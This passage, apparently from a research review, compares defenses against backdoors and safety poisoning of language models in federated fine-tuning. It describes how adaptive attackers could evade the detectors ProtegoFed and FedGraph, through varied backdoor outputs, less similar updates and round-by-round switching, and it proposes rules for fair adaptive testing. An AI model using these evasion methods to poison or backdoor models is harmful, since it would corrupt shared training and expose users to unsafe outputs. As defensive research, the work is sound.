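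Zhao and colleagues also tested one adaptive attack. ProtegoFed relies on a backdoor's tendency to produce the same output for many different prompts, so they built a backdoor with four outputs. The share of poisoned examples that ProtegoFed found fell to 62%, but the attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defense, so evading detection did not help the attacker.

The result is reassuring about that backdoor, but less so about safety poisoning, which teaches a different harmful answer to almost every request. If four outputs were enough to hide over a third of the poisoned examples, thousands of outputs might hide many more. Safety poisoning also works, unlike the four-output backdoor. Zhao and colleagues didn't test ProtegoFed against safety poisoning.

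### Attackers who agree too much

Most older rules flag clients whose updates differ from the rest. *FedGraph* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searches for clients whose updates are too similar, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the other clients. It groups clients with similar descriptions and drops those that don't fit the largest group.

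They tested this on triggered backdoors with ten clients, all taking part in every round. Up to four were malicious, with half of their data poisoned. When the attackers tried to make Llama 2 give hostile answers, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly dropped 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed caught 23% of malicious updates and wrongly dropped about half of the honest ones.

One of the attacks was meant to make the model answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, but the model answered many of them without the trigger, so the attack was close to ordinary safety poisoning. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the range over five kinds of trigger.

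| Model | Plain averaging, no trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | Plain averaging, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40–47 | 0–1 | 43–57 | 1–21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28–32 | 0–1 | 28–38 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 45–64 | 0–14 | 38–46 | 0–18 |

These are large improvements, though they don't support the abstract's claim that success rates stay consistently below 10%.

The models may also have been damaged. Perplexity with FedGraph was 353, as if the model were choosing each token evenly among 353 options. With plain averaging it was 255,749, which is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models. Either the measurement was wrong or training had badly damaged the models, and a damaged model's answers to harmful requests are hard to interpret.

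Chen and colleagues didn't build an attack tailored to FedGraph, but they argue that attackers who hid by using fewer clients or less poison would also weaken their attack. When one client out of ten was malicious, FedGraph caught only 30% to 40% of that client's updates. But the attack succeeded only 10% of the time on average when the server simply averaged all updates, and at most 1% of the time with FedGraph.

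This dilemma may not exist for other attacks. A single malicious client out of ten did serious damage in Ye and colleagues' test of safety poisoning, and one was also enough for the targeted refusals above. With three malicious clients, FedGraph did poorly on one of the five triggers. It caught only 17% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

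The argument also leaves out an attacker whose clients keep up the attack but make their updates less similar. FedGraph depends on that similarity. It could also wrongly treat honest clients as malicious if two hospitals in the same chain have similar records and send similar updates.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports that existing defenses, including FreqFed, stopped triggered backdoors in its federated tests. Chen and colleagues found that FreqFed missed most triggered backdoors in theirs. Both groups used Llama 2 7B, but their tests differed in the number of attackers, the training settings and the honest data. FreqFed's results varied this much against attackers who didn't adapt, so a good score in one setup is weak evidence of how a defense would do against an attacker who does.

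### Do several defenses work better than one?

Several defenses should work better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of malicious updates. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if both miss the same updates. Even if both miss the same updates, their false alarms can add up. If each check independently flags 5% of honest clients, together they flag nearly 10%.

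An adaptive attacker looks for updates that pass every check at once, so checks that fail independently in an ordinary test may still fail together. A weight detector combined with a test on secret prompts is a stronger defense than two detectors that both examine adapter weights.

The best evidence for layering defenses comes from Zhao and colleagues, who combined ProtegoFed with FreqFed. In their test, honest clients had poisoned data, and up to 40% of all clients were malicious, skipping the cleaning step and sending the server misleading group centres. The honest clients still found over 99% of their poisoned examples. When 40% of clients were malicious, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time against ProtegoFed alone and never against the combination.

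ProtegoFed and FreqFed complement each other. Honest clients use ProtegoFed to clean their data, which makes their updates look different from the attackers', so FreqFed can separate them. Without this cleaning, FreqFed can't find the malicious clients because the honest ones carry the same backdoor. FreqFed is still needed because ProtegoFed can't make a malicious client clean its data.

Adding another defense doesn't always help. Older aggregation rules added little to Ye and colleagues' retraining, and Noh and Baek's client-side filter barely changed the AdvBench score once the server was repairing the model every round.

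For safety poisoning, the most promising combination is probably screening during training, followed by a repair that retrains the model on an outside model's data. Screening protects clients while training continues, and the repair can undo damage that screening missed without identifying the attackers. An attacker would need updates that pass the screening and do damage that the repair doesn't undo. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their screening with a repair afterwards, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The combination would also do little against targeted refusals unless the server tested for them separately.

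### What a fair test would specify

A fair test must specify what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, provides a useful template. Its adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. The attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, and the researchers refine the attack separately for each defense.

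In a federation, the attacker would know the merging rule, the type of probe and the kind of repair data, and would see the global adapter in each round it joins. The server could keep its test prompts and the probe's exact weights secret. A second test should also give the attacker the weights, because a probe trained on public datasets may be easy to approximate.

The test should vary the number of malicious clients from one to just under half of all clients, because FedGraph's detection rate changed so much between one attacker and four. It should also cover full participation and random client selection, where attackers can be a majority in some rounds.

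The rules must then limit what malicious clients can do. An attacker who can only choose training data is much weaker than one who can edit the update, overstate how much data it holds or send a false shadow adapter. A realistic server would cap the length of updates, and the attacker should know the cap.

These rules should also cover timing. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defense for single models against attackers who change their training settings, loss function and data order. In one schedule, 1,600 steps on school mathematics come before 400 steps on harmful examples, and in another the harmful steps come first. A federated version of this test would let clients switch between honest and harmful training from round to round, which would test the decision to freeze trust after round 20.

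Researchers should judge a defense by the worst result the attacker can achieve within these limits, and report how many attempts it took. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Researchers should also run each evasive attack without the defense, as Zhao and colleagues did. Otherwise, an attack too weak to work at all would count as a success for the defense.

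Safety scores should cover disguised harmful requests as well as blunt ones, and should compare how often the model refuses matched harmless questions about different groups. Usefulness scores should include accuracy on the clients' own tasks and the share of honest clients' training that the server discards. An attacker might settle for making the defense expel the only hospital in the federation, and the defense would still pass a test that measured only harmful answers.
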